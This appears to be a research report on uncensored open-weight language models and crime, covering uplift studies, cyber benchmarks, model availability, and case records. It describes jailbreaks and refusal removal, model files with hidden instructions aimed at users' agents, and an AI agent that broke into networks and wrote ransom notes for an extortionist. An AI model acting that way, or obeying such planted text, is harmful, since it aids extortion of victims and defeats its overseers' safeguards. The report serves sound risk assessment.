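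Grading 100,000 answers evens out random mistakes, but not a consistent bias. Because high scores are rare, even a small bias could matter. If GPT-4.1 wrongly moved one answer in fifty from level 3 to level 4, those mistakes would make up more than a third of the 5.6%. A language model might make this mistake by treating a fluent, complete-looking draft as ready to send when an experienced fraud investigator would see that it wouldn't fool anyone. The gap between uncensored and other models is probably too large for grading mistakes to explain, but the exact percentages are less reliable than their narrow error margins suggest.

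#### From fraud to extortion and laundering

The study has no scenario for ransomware, extortion or money laundering. Its results probably apply best to extortion letters, which, like messages impersonating an executive, must be convincing and put pressure on the recipient. They are much less informative about laundering, which requires specialised information and reliable contacts, or about ransomware, which has to work when run. If removing refusals mostly makes a model more likely to comply, extortionists stand to gain more from it than launderers.

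Some features of the design make the models look less helpful than they might be in practice. The study used prompts fixed in advance to isolate the effect of framing a request as criminal or lawful, so the tester never pointed out a mistake, supplied a missing detail or asked for a different tone. A real offender would keep asking for changes until the draft was good enough. Both uncensored models were small by current standards, and much stronger open-weight models are now available. The study covered only text, while impersonation increasingly involves cloned voices and video.

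Other features of the study may overstate how much the models help. No one in the study tried to deceive anybody, so it doesn't show whether a ready-to-use message would lead to a successful fraud. The sequence of twelve prompts also assumes an offender who already knows what to ask at each stage. Police and policy officials helped write these questions, and a beginner might not think of many of them.

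### The missing baseline

Mai and colleagues judged uplift only against experts' estimates of what a web search would find. Experts may overestimate what a beginner would find because they know where to look, or underestimate it if they are unaware of how much criminals already share.

The biology study *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured such a baseline. It compared beginners who had language models with beginners who had only ordinary internet access. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with language models. On a test of practical virology, the average score was 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with language models. Without the internet-only group, a score of 17% would look like evidence that the models barely helped.

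Such studies take a lot of work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, also uses internet access as its baseline. The researchers invited over 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered, and checked every registration by hand. They ended up with 527 usable "red teams" across four subjects and three experimental groups.

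A similar study of extortion could ask volunteers to prepare a demand to a fictional company, with or without an uncensored model, so nobody would have to contact a real victim. Experts could then score the demands without knowing which group had written each one. Internet access alone would still be too low a baseline for ransomware, since a criminal can also buy tools, network access and negotiating help. The most relevant comparison would be between an affiliate who has those services and one who also has an uncensored model.

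### Newer tests with agents

Testing agents avoids part of the grading problem because software can check whether they completed a task. In *Abliterated, but Better?*, Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026) tested two current open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, alongside versions that other people had released as uncensored. Publishers often label such versions "abliterated." The fraud study lacked this paired comparison, but the tasks here involve hacking rather than fraud.

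The agents tried to exploit real vulnerabilities in isolated copies of web applications (CVE-Bench) and to reproduce known software flaws (CyberGym). On the 78 CVE-Bench tasks, the uncensored DeepSeek model completed three fewer than the original, and the uncensored GLM model completed the same number as its original. On 120 CyberGym tasks, the uncensored DeepSeek model completed two more than the original. Only the uncensored GLM model did clearly better than its original, completing 36 CyberGym tasks compared with 22.

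That last gain is probably not just luck, since it remains statistically significant after correcting for four comparisons. But it may have little to do with refusals. Zabihi and Pelaseyed used a language model to look for refusals in excerpts from the original models' runs, and it labelled none, though the excerpts were incomplete and some refusals could have gone unnoticed. Whoever released the uncensored version may also have changed more than its refusals. The original GLM model did better in separate tests on the same 120 tasks, run through commercial providers, though neither the models nor the conditions were necessarily identical.

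If the original models weren't refusing the tasks, removing refusals couldn't have unlocked any more help. The tasks were technical exercises in a test environment, with no victim and no ransom demand. The purpose of an extortion letter is much more obvious, so removing refusals could still help a lot with extortion even if it doesn't help with hacking exercises. But if an ordinary open-weight model will do technical work without refusing, a criminal may not need an uncensored one for that part of an attack.

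Zabihi and Pelaseyed ran each task only once under each condition, so repeating the tests could change some of the smaller differences. They also describe an earlier study by David and Gervais of 1,500 security-agent runs, in which removing refusals greatly improved some model families and made others worse. The effect seems to depend on the model and task, so an average over many models may not predict what any one of them will do.

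## How capable are the open models whose refusals can be removed?

An uncensored model can do at most what the original could have done if it had never refused, unless somebody also trains it for a particular job. The danger from uncensored models therefore depends heavily on how capable open-weight models are, and they are improving quickly.

The uncensored models in UK AISI's fraud study had at most 24 billion parameters. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 750 billion, according to *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, an evaluation by the AI security firm Irregular. Its successor, GLM-5.3, came out two months later and scored more than twice as high on one test of writing attack code. Small models could already draft scam messages, so newer ones may not add much to that task. But results from the small models of 2024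 and 2025 are a poor guide to the technical work a criminal could do with an open model now.

A model as large as GLM-5.2 needs expensive hardware. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran it on cloud servers with data-centre chips for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It used a compact version that stores each parameter in about one byte, so the weights alone would need roughly 750 gigabytes of memory, far more than a laptop has. A criminal could rent similar servers, but would need an account with a cloud company and lose some of the privacy of running a model at home.

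### How far open models trail closed ones

Closed models are those whose developers keep the weights private. Researchers often measure the gap between open and closed models in months. They find the closed model that scored about as well as a new open one, then compare the release dates.

The leading open models of the first half of 2026 trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The gap was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

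The four-month figure comes from 70 separate technical tasks, from beginner to expert level, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks, where an agent has to carry out a long attack by itself. One network has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to attack, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its set-up to get the best out of them.

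Open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt on a network cost about $85 with either Claude model and $46 with GLM-5.2. An attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, cost $1.19 but did not get as far.

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the same 32-step network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it a way in. But the simulated network has no active defenders, and setting off alarms doesn't count against an agent.

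UK AISI warned that its comparison could not predict whether open models would match the sharp improvement it had seen in two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The estimates for GLM-5.3, which was released in August, fall within the same range as before. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that CAISI put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its longer estimate on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The two estimates probably differ because they rest on different tests.

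### What GLM-5.2 could do, and what it refused

A gap of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Mythos Preview, announced two months after Opus 4.6, scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which tests how well models write exploits.

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make the program do something its owner did not intend. ExploitBench, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model's score depends on how much control its exploits gain over V8. CAISI also used CTF-Archive, a set of difficult hacking puzzles.

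| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | 39.3% |

CAISI switched off the closed models' provider-side safeguards for these tests, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the scores suggest.

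To test GLM-5.2's refusals, CAISI then wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly available jailbreaks. That jailbreak also often made the answers less detailed. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI gave it to carry out as an agent.

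The ten tasks had no stated criminal purpose, and security researchers do similar work to test software. GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend more on how obviously malicious a request is than on how useful the answer would be to an attacker. This fits the results of Zabihi and Pelaseyed's hacking tests and strengthens the case that criminals may not need an uncensored model for technical work.

CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The 30 requests measure what someone can get through wording alone, so they provide very little evidence about a modified copy, which might answer all 30.

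### GLM-5.3

According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for more safety work.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected defenders. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 developed a working exploit in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives the counts as 50 and 56 out of 410, a difference small enough to be chance.

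Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards in place.

Fasano and colleagues wrote their analysis for Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and may benefit if customers and governments see open models as dangerous. But CAISI, which sells no products, broadly agrees about GLM-5.3's abilities. In September it called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. CAISI's estimate of a four-month gap also fits Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 nearly tied with Mythos Preview, since Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

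The bypass rates have less independent support. They also matter less for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals instead of working around them.

#### A second government test

GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 out of 16 on ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing, in an evaluation by Japan's AI Safety Institute, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. GLM-5.2 scored 3.37, and Claude Opus 4.8, included for comparison, scored 5.22. The institute obtained both GLM scores after changing three settings in the test software. Before the change, GLM-5.3 had scored 0.61 and GLM-5.2 had scored 2.80. The institute found from the records that GLM-5.3 had never used the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so nothing it wrote for them could earn points.

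CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 was even higher, about 9.8, but CAISI counted the best of three tries at each task, while the Japanese institute allowed one.

A low score can therefore mean that a model lacks the skill or that the testers did not set it up properly. The Japanese institute notes that attackers can also change an open model's tools and instructions until something works. A beginner might well give up after a result like the first one, but a persistent criminal with some technical knowledge might keep trying. The final run cost only about $679 for all 41 tasks.

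The most advanced result on ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code in the target program. In July, Kimi K3 did not achieve it on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20. GLM-5.3 achieved it on seven in the Japanese test. The testers and settings differed, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but open models evidently gained a serious new ability within about a month.

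These exploits would not be enough to take over a computer, because the institute tested V8 without the other protections that surround it in a real browser. All the flaws were already public, and GLM-5.3's training data may have included descriptions of them, or even finished exploits, so the test is weak evidence that the model can discover new flaws. That limitation matters less for ransomware, because companies that have not installed the fix for an old flaw are still exposed to it.

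#### Longer attacks

Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could link many steps into a complete attack, using 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, coordinate steps that depended on each other and recover from mistakes. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once. In those three, it moved through simulated networks, coordinated several machines and obtained the target data.

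GLM-5.3's result was the best Irregular had recorded for an open model, but well short of the best closed ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate, non-identical assessment, AsiaOne reports. GLM-5.3's success rate is also unclear, because completing a scenario "at least once" could mean succeeding every time or only after many failures.

In a different test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model reproduced from memory played a part in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model repeatedly output memorised code even when Irregular explicitly told it not to. Recalling the original program probably made the planted flaws easier to spot. An attacker looking for a flaw that has always been in a program has no clean original to compare it with, so this test may overstate how well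 GLM-5.3 would find flaws in practice.

According to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by early October, more than a month after Z.ai released its weights. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but investigators would often struggle to identify a model that an attacker ran privately.

### Testing a model without its refusals

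CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals in place, and Irregular used the official release of GLM-5.3. Neither aimed to measure what a skilled person could get the models to do by modifying their weights.

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI removed the model's refusals and trained it further in biology and hacking, the two areas that worried the company most, to make it as capable as possible. The modified model still did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk threshold in both areas. It was perhaps slightly more capable in biology than other developers' open models, but it did not substantially advance what was already available. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

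OpenAI was judging its own product, and another team might have found a better way to train it. Still, this kind of test measures the risk of releasing weights much better than counting refusals does. If a developer cannot make its model dangerous with a large budget and full knowledge of how it works, a criminal probably can't either.

The conclusion about gpt-oss applied to the models of its time. GLM-5.2 matches a closed model released about ten months after o3. Comparing each new model only with the open models already available can also miss a large change that builds up over many small steps. A developer could avoid this by comparing its model with a fixed level of capability as well, as OpenAI did with its "High" threshold.

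### What these tests leave out

Most ransomware affiliates don't need to write browser engine exploits, since they can buy access to a network and rent the ransomware. A model that scores high on ExploitBench may be more useful to access brokers, or to a closed group that wants to avoid buying from others.

The simulated networks are closer to an affiliate's work. The agent starts inside the network, with roughly the access a broker sells, and is tested on whether it can get through the rest. Affiliates keep most of the ransom partly because this skill is scarce. UK AISI estimates that a long attempt with GLM-5.2 costs $46, about a tenth of the average price of network access. An agent that succeeded once in ten attempts could be worth using for someone who buys cheap access in bulk, although in a real company each failure might alert the defenders and waste the access.

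None of these tests covers what happens after the break-in. The models did not have to work out which companies could afford to pay, or which stolen files would do the most damage if published. They did not have to write threats, bargain with a professional negotiator, convince a victim that a gang would keep its promise, recruit partners, or divide and launder the money. UK AISI says its results do not support inferences about non-cyber capabilities.

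A model could be good at some of this work without any skill at writing exploits. Sorting stolen documents and corresponding with victims mostly require reading and writing, which far weaker models can do to some extent. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, and that privately run agents could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. That is plausible for tasks an agent can do on a computer, but less so for finding trustworthy partners and people willing to handle dirty money.

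## How widely available are uncensored models?

People don't need to know how to remove a model's refusals to get an uncensored one, because others have already uploaded thousands. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, gives the most detailed recent count. The company found 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, which store the weights less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer.

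The supply of uncensored models has grown quickly. People published about 89 original uncensored models a month until late 2025, when somebody released a program that automates most of the work of making them. The rate then rose to about 338 a month. The number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055, though 61% of those accounts have published only one.

Small models are the easiest to run at home, and 41% of the models 10a Labs found have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. But people also modify the strongest open models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the site hosted uncensored versions of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 by November 2026. These models are free to download, but they are so large that few people own the hardware to run them.

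### Why the counts differ

Lin and colleagues found 11,598 uncensored models in their 2025 study, more than three times the number of original models that 10a Labs counted. The figures differ mainly because the two counts treated copies differently. Nearly three-quarters of the models Lin and colleagues found were compressed copies, which leaves 2,951 others. Including copies and merged models (which combine the weights of several models) brings 10a Labs' total to 12,182.

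| Counted by | Period | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | To July 2025 | 11,598 | Originals, copies and models that never had safeguards |
| Sokhansanj | To 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories with labels suggesting weakened refusals |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 12,182 | Originals, copies and merged models |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models that carry one of a few tags |

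The two largest totals are so close partly by coincidence, since they cover different periods and use different definitions. 10a Labs counted models that someone had deliberately modified, while Lin and colleagues counted any model without effective safeguards, including some whose developers had never trained them to refuse.

The methods also differ. 10a Labs searched for keywords, checked the accounts of known producers, and had GPT-5 sort the results. Lin and colleagues followed the links between models, so they could also find uncensored models with unremarkable names. They compared methods on 2,436 models whose status they had already established from published descriptions. Keyword matching classified 74% of them correctly, a Llama model reading the descriptions 85%, and their own method 99%. GPT-5 is stronger than that Llama model, but no human checked its classifications, so 10a Labs'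 error rate is unknown.

The July 2026 figure counts only models with particular tags, and uploaders can choose other tags or none. The supply therefore may not have shrunk, even though the figure is lower than 10a Labs' total for March.

### Why deleting an original leaves its copies

A compressed copy is a complete model that runs without the original, and it is usually stored on someone else's account. If the original's creator or Hugging Face deletes the original, the copies remain available.

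10a Labs found an average of about 2.4 copies for each original. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or roughly nine each, while the rest averaged about two. Some originals may have no public copies, and deleting one of those could make the model hard to find. The models people most want probably have the most copies.

Producers and copiers are mostly different people. About 24% of producers also publish copies, and three accounts made 52% of all copies. One of these accounts takes requests from the public. Another has converted more than 26,000 models, of which only about 6% are uncensored, so it seems to copy uncensored models mainly because it copies nearly everything.

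After 10a Labs had collected its data, the third account disappeared from Hugging Face, along with 936 compressed models, or 11% of all the copies in the study. 10a Labs writes that these models persist as other copies elsewhere, but doesn't say how many do.

Copies on other websites make uncensored models even harder to remove from circulation. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five platforms besides Hugging Face, some of which mirror it automatically. A beginner who knows only one website may give up when a model disappears from it, but a determined criminal can look on another or use a saved copy.

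### What people build with them

10a Labs also searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for applications built around uncensored models. It found 1,643 that used such a model, recommended one or had one as the default. General chatbots made up 37% of these, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs each made up 16%.

A language model classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, again with no human check. It classed all the others as ambiguous, meaning they could serve lawful or harmful purposes. Since those were the only two results, even a program for summarising private letters would have counted as ambiguous. The definition of "malicious" was also broad, covering hacking, fraud, malware and content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards, which could include a good deal of erotic fiction. Only nine of the applications were dedicated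 malware generators.

In the 2025 study, two security professionals reviewed 229 GitHub applications and judged 14 of them (about 6%) to be malicious, a much smaller share than 10a Labs' 25%. All 14 were for role-play or storytelling, and none was for hacking. 10a Labs' search was later and wider, which may explain some of the difference, but its figure is weakly supported because it relies on a model's unchecked judgement.

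Lin and colleagues found that ten of 52 websites running on uncensored models offered help with hacking or malicious code. Sexual role-play was far more common, with 37 websites offering it.

### What downloads and uploads measure

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model, let alone how many commit crimes with it. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, explains that bots, automated software tests and repeated downloads inflate the counts, especially for small models. The counts can also be too low, because a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. The report still finds that downloads follow the same trends as other usage data, so they are reasonable evidence of which models are popular.

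The uncensored models in the 2025 study averaged 15,461 downloads each, but ten models accounted for nearly half of all downloads. The most popular, with almost 20 million, was an ordinary model from the French company Mistral that had no moderation built in. Most people who downloaded it were probably looking for a good small model rather than one that would answer criminal questions.

The number of uploads mainly shows how easy it has become to make and copy models, since one person with an automated system can publish hundreds regardless of demand. 10a Labs found that the number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, months before the jump in uploads, and that this coincided with easier ways to install models at home. A criminal needs only one good model, so more uploads make little difference unless they are better than the existing ones.

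Criminal forums are more relevant to the question, and uncensored models seldom came up there. Lin and colleagues searched three forums for the names of the models they had identified and found 32 relevant listings, which mentioned 61 models. Most of these listings promoted an application. In the others, experienced users explained how to set up a free alternative to the paid services. Such a search would miss private chats and people who download a model without telling anyone.

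### Paid criminal chatbots

Since 2023, sellers on criminal forums have offered subscriptions to chatbots that they claim are unrestricted or specially trained for crime. Many buyers got an ordinary model under a new name, and some got nothing.

Lin, Liao and colleagues identified 14 of these services in 2023 and obtained nine, buying seven and getting two as free samples (*Malla*, 2024). At least four of the nine ran on OpenAI models, and two more relied on jailbreak prompts. The researchers could not confirm which models the other three used, although one appeared to use a free uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2. They also paid for WormGPT and FraudGPT, two well-known services that are now defunct, but never received access to either.

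WormGPT took in more than $28,000 in two months, which is only a couple of hundred monthly payments at its advertised price of €109. When Cisco Talos, a security research group, tried to buy access to FraudGPT, the seller negotiated at length, supplied a password that didn't work, and then asked for cryptocurrency in exchange for a way past the login page. Other victims reported the same experience.

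The working services varied in quality. Lin and colleagues found that two were good at writing malicious code that ran and evaded antivirus checks, and that another wrote phishing emails that got past a spam filter. Most were bad at building fake websites. A service could therefore be useful even if its seller had lied about which model it used.

Recent services look much the same. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) describes a December study in Russia in which the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined the leaked source code of one service. They found an open Mistral model that summarised public articles about cybersecurity and was instructed to pretend to be an AI without restrictions. It lacked the advertised ability to generate self-changing viruses. More than 4,000 people had registered, but only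 about 200 had paid.

Another service claimed not to rely on jailbreaking, but investigators traced it to rented access to Grok, xAI's commercial model, according to SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026). SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models* describes a third, which combined several legitimate models with instructions to ignore content policies. Nobody has examined enough services to say what share are relabelled, but Rapid7, another security company, also describes many as short-lived, deceptive or rebranded.

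These findings make advertisements weak evidence of new criminal capabilities, but they don't show that all the services are useless. The security company Sophos found that one service on sale in September 2026 could generate malware (Markovic, 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*).

#### What buyers thought of them

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, looked for signs that criminals found the chatbots useful. They collected 97,895 AI-related discussions from cybercrime forums, from November 2022 to December 2025, and read more than 3,000 of them closely. Many users asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking. Others were excited that a chatbot would discuss crime at all, though its answers were mostly general. Some complained that the chatbots couldn't produce working code without a lot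 of expert help. The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had successfully used these tools to learn or to build working software.

Forum users are an imperfect sample of criminals. Organised ransomware groups have little reason to post reviews, and the discussions end before the strongest open models of 2026 came out. Still, people who had paid for a powerful new tool would probably have boasted about it somewhere in three years of posts.

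Low interest in branded chatbots may also mean that criminals have found something cheaper. ReliaQuest reviewed dark-web forums in 2026 and reports that criminals increasingly prefer mainstream models and uncensored open-weight ones to dedicated criminal products. That preference makes sense if the paid product is a free model with new instructions, although a subscription saves the buyer from needing a powerful computer.

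### Malware aimed at the models' own users

Free models carry risks too. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, November 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models, at least four of them advertised as uncensored. Two contained a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of the user's computer. The other three contained hidden instructions meant to make a user's AI agent download and run harmful code.

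The five models had 2,428 downloads in total. The headline calls these victims, but Düzgün acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and a download doesn't prove that the malware ran. Five models out of millions is also a tiny share, though the scan could have missed malware hidden in other ways.

Two days later, Hugging Face had disabled all five. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that an exact copy of one of the files was still available on another platform, where it had 173 downloads. Copying keeps dangerous files in circulation as well as useful ones. Criminals who download uncensored models are convenient targets because they have good reason not to report an infection to the police.

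### Lawful demand

Most of the visible demand for uncensored models has little to do with financial crime. Lin and colleagues sorted their 11,598 models by what their developers said the models could do. About 30% offered sexual or other adult role-play, 20% offered adult storytelling, and fewer than 4% offered offensive cybersecurity, with some models counted in more than one group. Adult fiction is generally lawful, but the researchers also found role-play involving child sexual abuse, which is a serious crime in many countries.

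Security workers want models that will write attack code for testing their own systems or analyze malicious software without refusing. Fiction writers want models that will write convincing threats for their villains. Other people are annoyed by needless refusals to answer questions about subjects such as anatomy or medicine. In the 2025 study, 390 of the models offered help with those subjects. One developer of software for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that it only "turns a model into an answering machine".

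Businesses openly sell uncensored models. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned one and offers it at published prices alongside mainstream models. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that free uncensored models are "a natural magnet for the bad guys", and that offering them to everyone goes further than letting determined criminals make their own.

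Privacy is another common reason, since a model on a private computer doesn't send medical records, legal papers or personal confessions to a company. But any model that runs locally offers this privacy, whether or not it is uncensored. Hughes and colleagues, for example, sorted their forum posts with an ordinary open-weight model from OpenAI so that sensitive data about suspected criminals never left their server.

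## What have criminals been seen doing with language models?

Criminals have used language models to write ransomware, search stolen files, set ransom demands and move through victims' networks. In the best-documented cases, the model was closed and ran on its developer's servers. Investigators know much less about the models used in more recent attacks, and nobody has shown that any of the cases below involved an uncensored open-weight model.

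### Extortion and ransomware sales with Claude

In August 2025 Anthropic published a threat intelligence report on people who had misused its Claude models. One of them stole data from at least 17 organisations and threatened to publish it unless they paid. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions, and some demands exceeded $500,000.

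A person chose the crime and gave the instructions, while Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, did much of the work. It helped break into networks, chose which data to take, used stolen financial records to suggest how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. This is good evidence that a model can do the kind of analysis that some gangs pay specialists for. It is weaker evidence that the model did the work well, because a demand for $500,000 doesn't show that the victim paid.

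Anthropic also caught a seller, apparently based in Britain, who used Claude to develop ransomware, which they offered on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic believed that the seller could not have produced working software without Claude, though someone who asks a model to do everything may be lazy rather than incapable. If Anthropic was right, Claude gave the seller real help, but the buyers probably gained little, since they could already find kits at similar prices.

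Anthropic could identify the model with near certainty because the criminals were its own customers and it had records of what they asked. Outsiders can't check its other findings, such as the number of victims. The company has some reason to publicise its skill at catching criminals, but also to play down how much its product helped them.

Anthropic banned the accounts, but refusals and provider-side safeguards hadn't stopped Claude from helping with both crimes first. An uncensored model therefore wasn't necessary, even for openly criminal work.

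### The ransomware that came from a university

In the same week, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it called PromptLock. The program sent requests to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and ran the code the model wrote in reply. ESET said from the start that PromptLock looked like a proof of concept and that it had not seen the program in a real attack.

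In early September, researchers at New York University explained that they had built the program to study whether a language model could run a ransomware attack by itself. No criminals or victims were involved. While testing the program, the researchers had uploaded it to a website that checks files for malware, without marking it as academic work. ESET updated its announcement to say that the university's prototype closely resembled the samples it had found.

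The PromptLock prototype showed that such an attack could be cheap. The university reported that a complete run would cost about 70 cents at commercial prices, and that the models picked out 63% to 96% of the sensitive files, depending on the kind of computer. PromptLock used OpenAI's ordinary release of gpt-oss, not an uncensored version.

ESET could name the model only because the program's code referred to it. If the model had run on an attacker's computer and sent finished commands to the victim's network, ESET would have seen the commands but not the model. ESET learned who wrote the program because the authors came forward, which criminals rarely do.

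### Attacks that agents helped to run

#### JadePuffer

Security researchers use the name JadePuffer for an attacker that appears to rely on an AI agent. Sysdig, a cloud-security company, reported two of its attacks in July 2026. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the earlier one as the first documented ransomware campaign that a language model ran from start to finish. In the later one, JadePuffer returned to the same installation of a program for building AI applications and got in through a flaw that the US government had listed as actively exploited more than a year before.

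JadePuffer returned with ransomware designed to lock trained AI models and the data used to build them. Sysdig estimates that redoing the work lost since the last backup would cost $75,000 to $500,000 per model. After failing to install the ransomware, the agent wrote six scripts in under five and a half minutes and ended up with a method that worked.

People presumably chose the aim and expected to collect the money. The ransomware lets its operators add more file types for each campaign, which suggests they planned to use it on other victims. But Sysdig found no means of stealing data and no leak site, so a victim with good backups would have had little reason to pay.

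Sysdig linked the two attacks because the ransomware contained the same extortion contact address as in the earlier attack. Sysdig had already published that address, so a copycat could have used it, but would have been directing the ransom to somebody else. The link is therefore fairly strong, though it doesn't show who is behind the attacks. Mascellino does not name the language model.

#### The 3AM attack on schools

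In November 2026, the security company Bitdefender published Baciu's investigation *3AM Hits European Schools*, which describes a more conventional ransomware attack. An affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group broke into a school in Britain and used its network to reach other schools.

Baciu thinks a person chose each new task, while a model wrote the commands and corrected them when they failed. The evidence is mostly about timing. Nine retries each came after 40 to 101 seconds, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten everything, and a person would normally need longer for a complete rewrite. Starting a new task took minutes, about as long as a person needs to read the results and decide what to do next. The commands also contained mistakes typical of writing from memory instead of checking a manual.

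All of this evidence is indirect. Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's machine, so it could not identify the model, tell whether it ran locally, or rule out that a person was copying text between a chatbot and the school's network. JadePuffer's six scripts, which averaged one every 54 seconds, fit the same pattern, but speed alone isn't enough to tell an autonomous agent from a person with a chatbot.

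The attack used familiar techniques and, apart from the ransomware, mostly tools already on the schools' computers. Baciu suggests that the model was well suited to connecting the schools' separate networks, a fiddly job that fails if one detail is wrong. An unskilled affiliate would need that sort of help. But nobody knows how skilled this affiliate was, so it's unclear from this case whether the model made the attack possible or only made it less tedious.

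### What British and American agencies report

Government agencies hear about attacks from many organisations but publish less detail about each one. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were using programs designed for security testing, in which a language model plans an attack and carries it out with ordinary hacking tools.

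These programs are not language models themselves, so attackers have to connect them to one. The NCSC says attackers use "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to companies' hosted models without permission. A criminal who can't get an account with a major AI company can therefore run an open model or use a closed one through a reseller.

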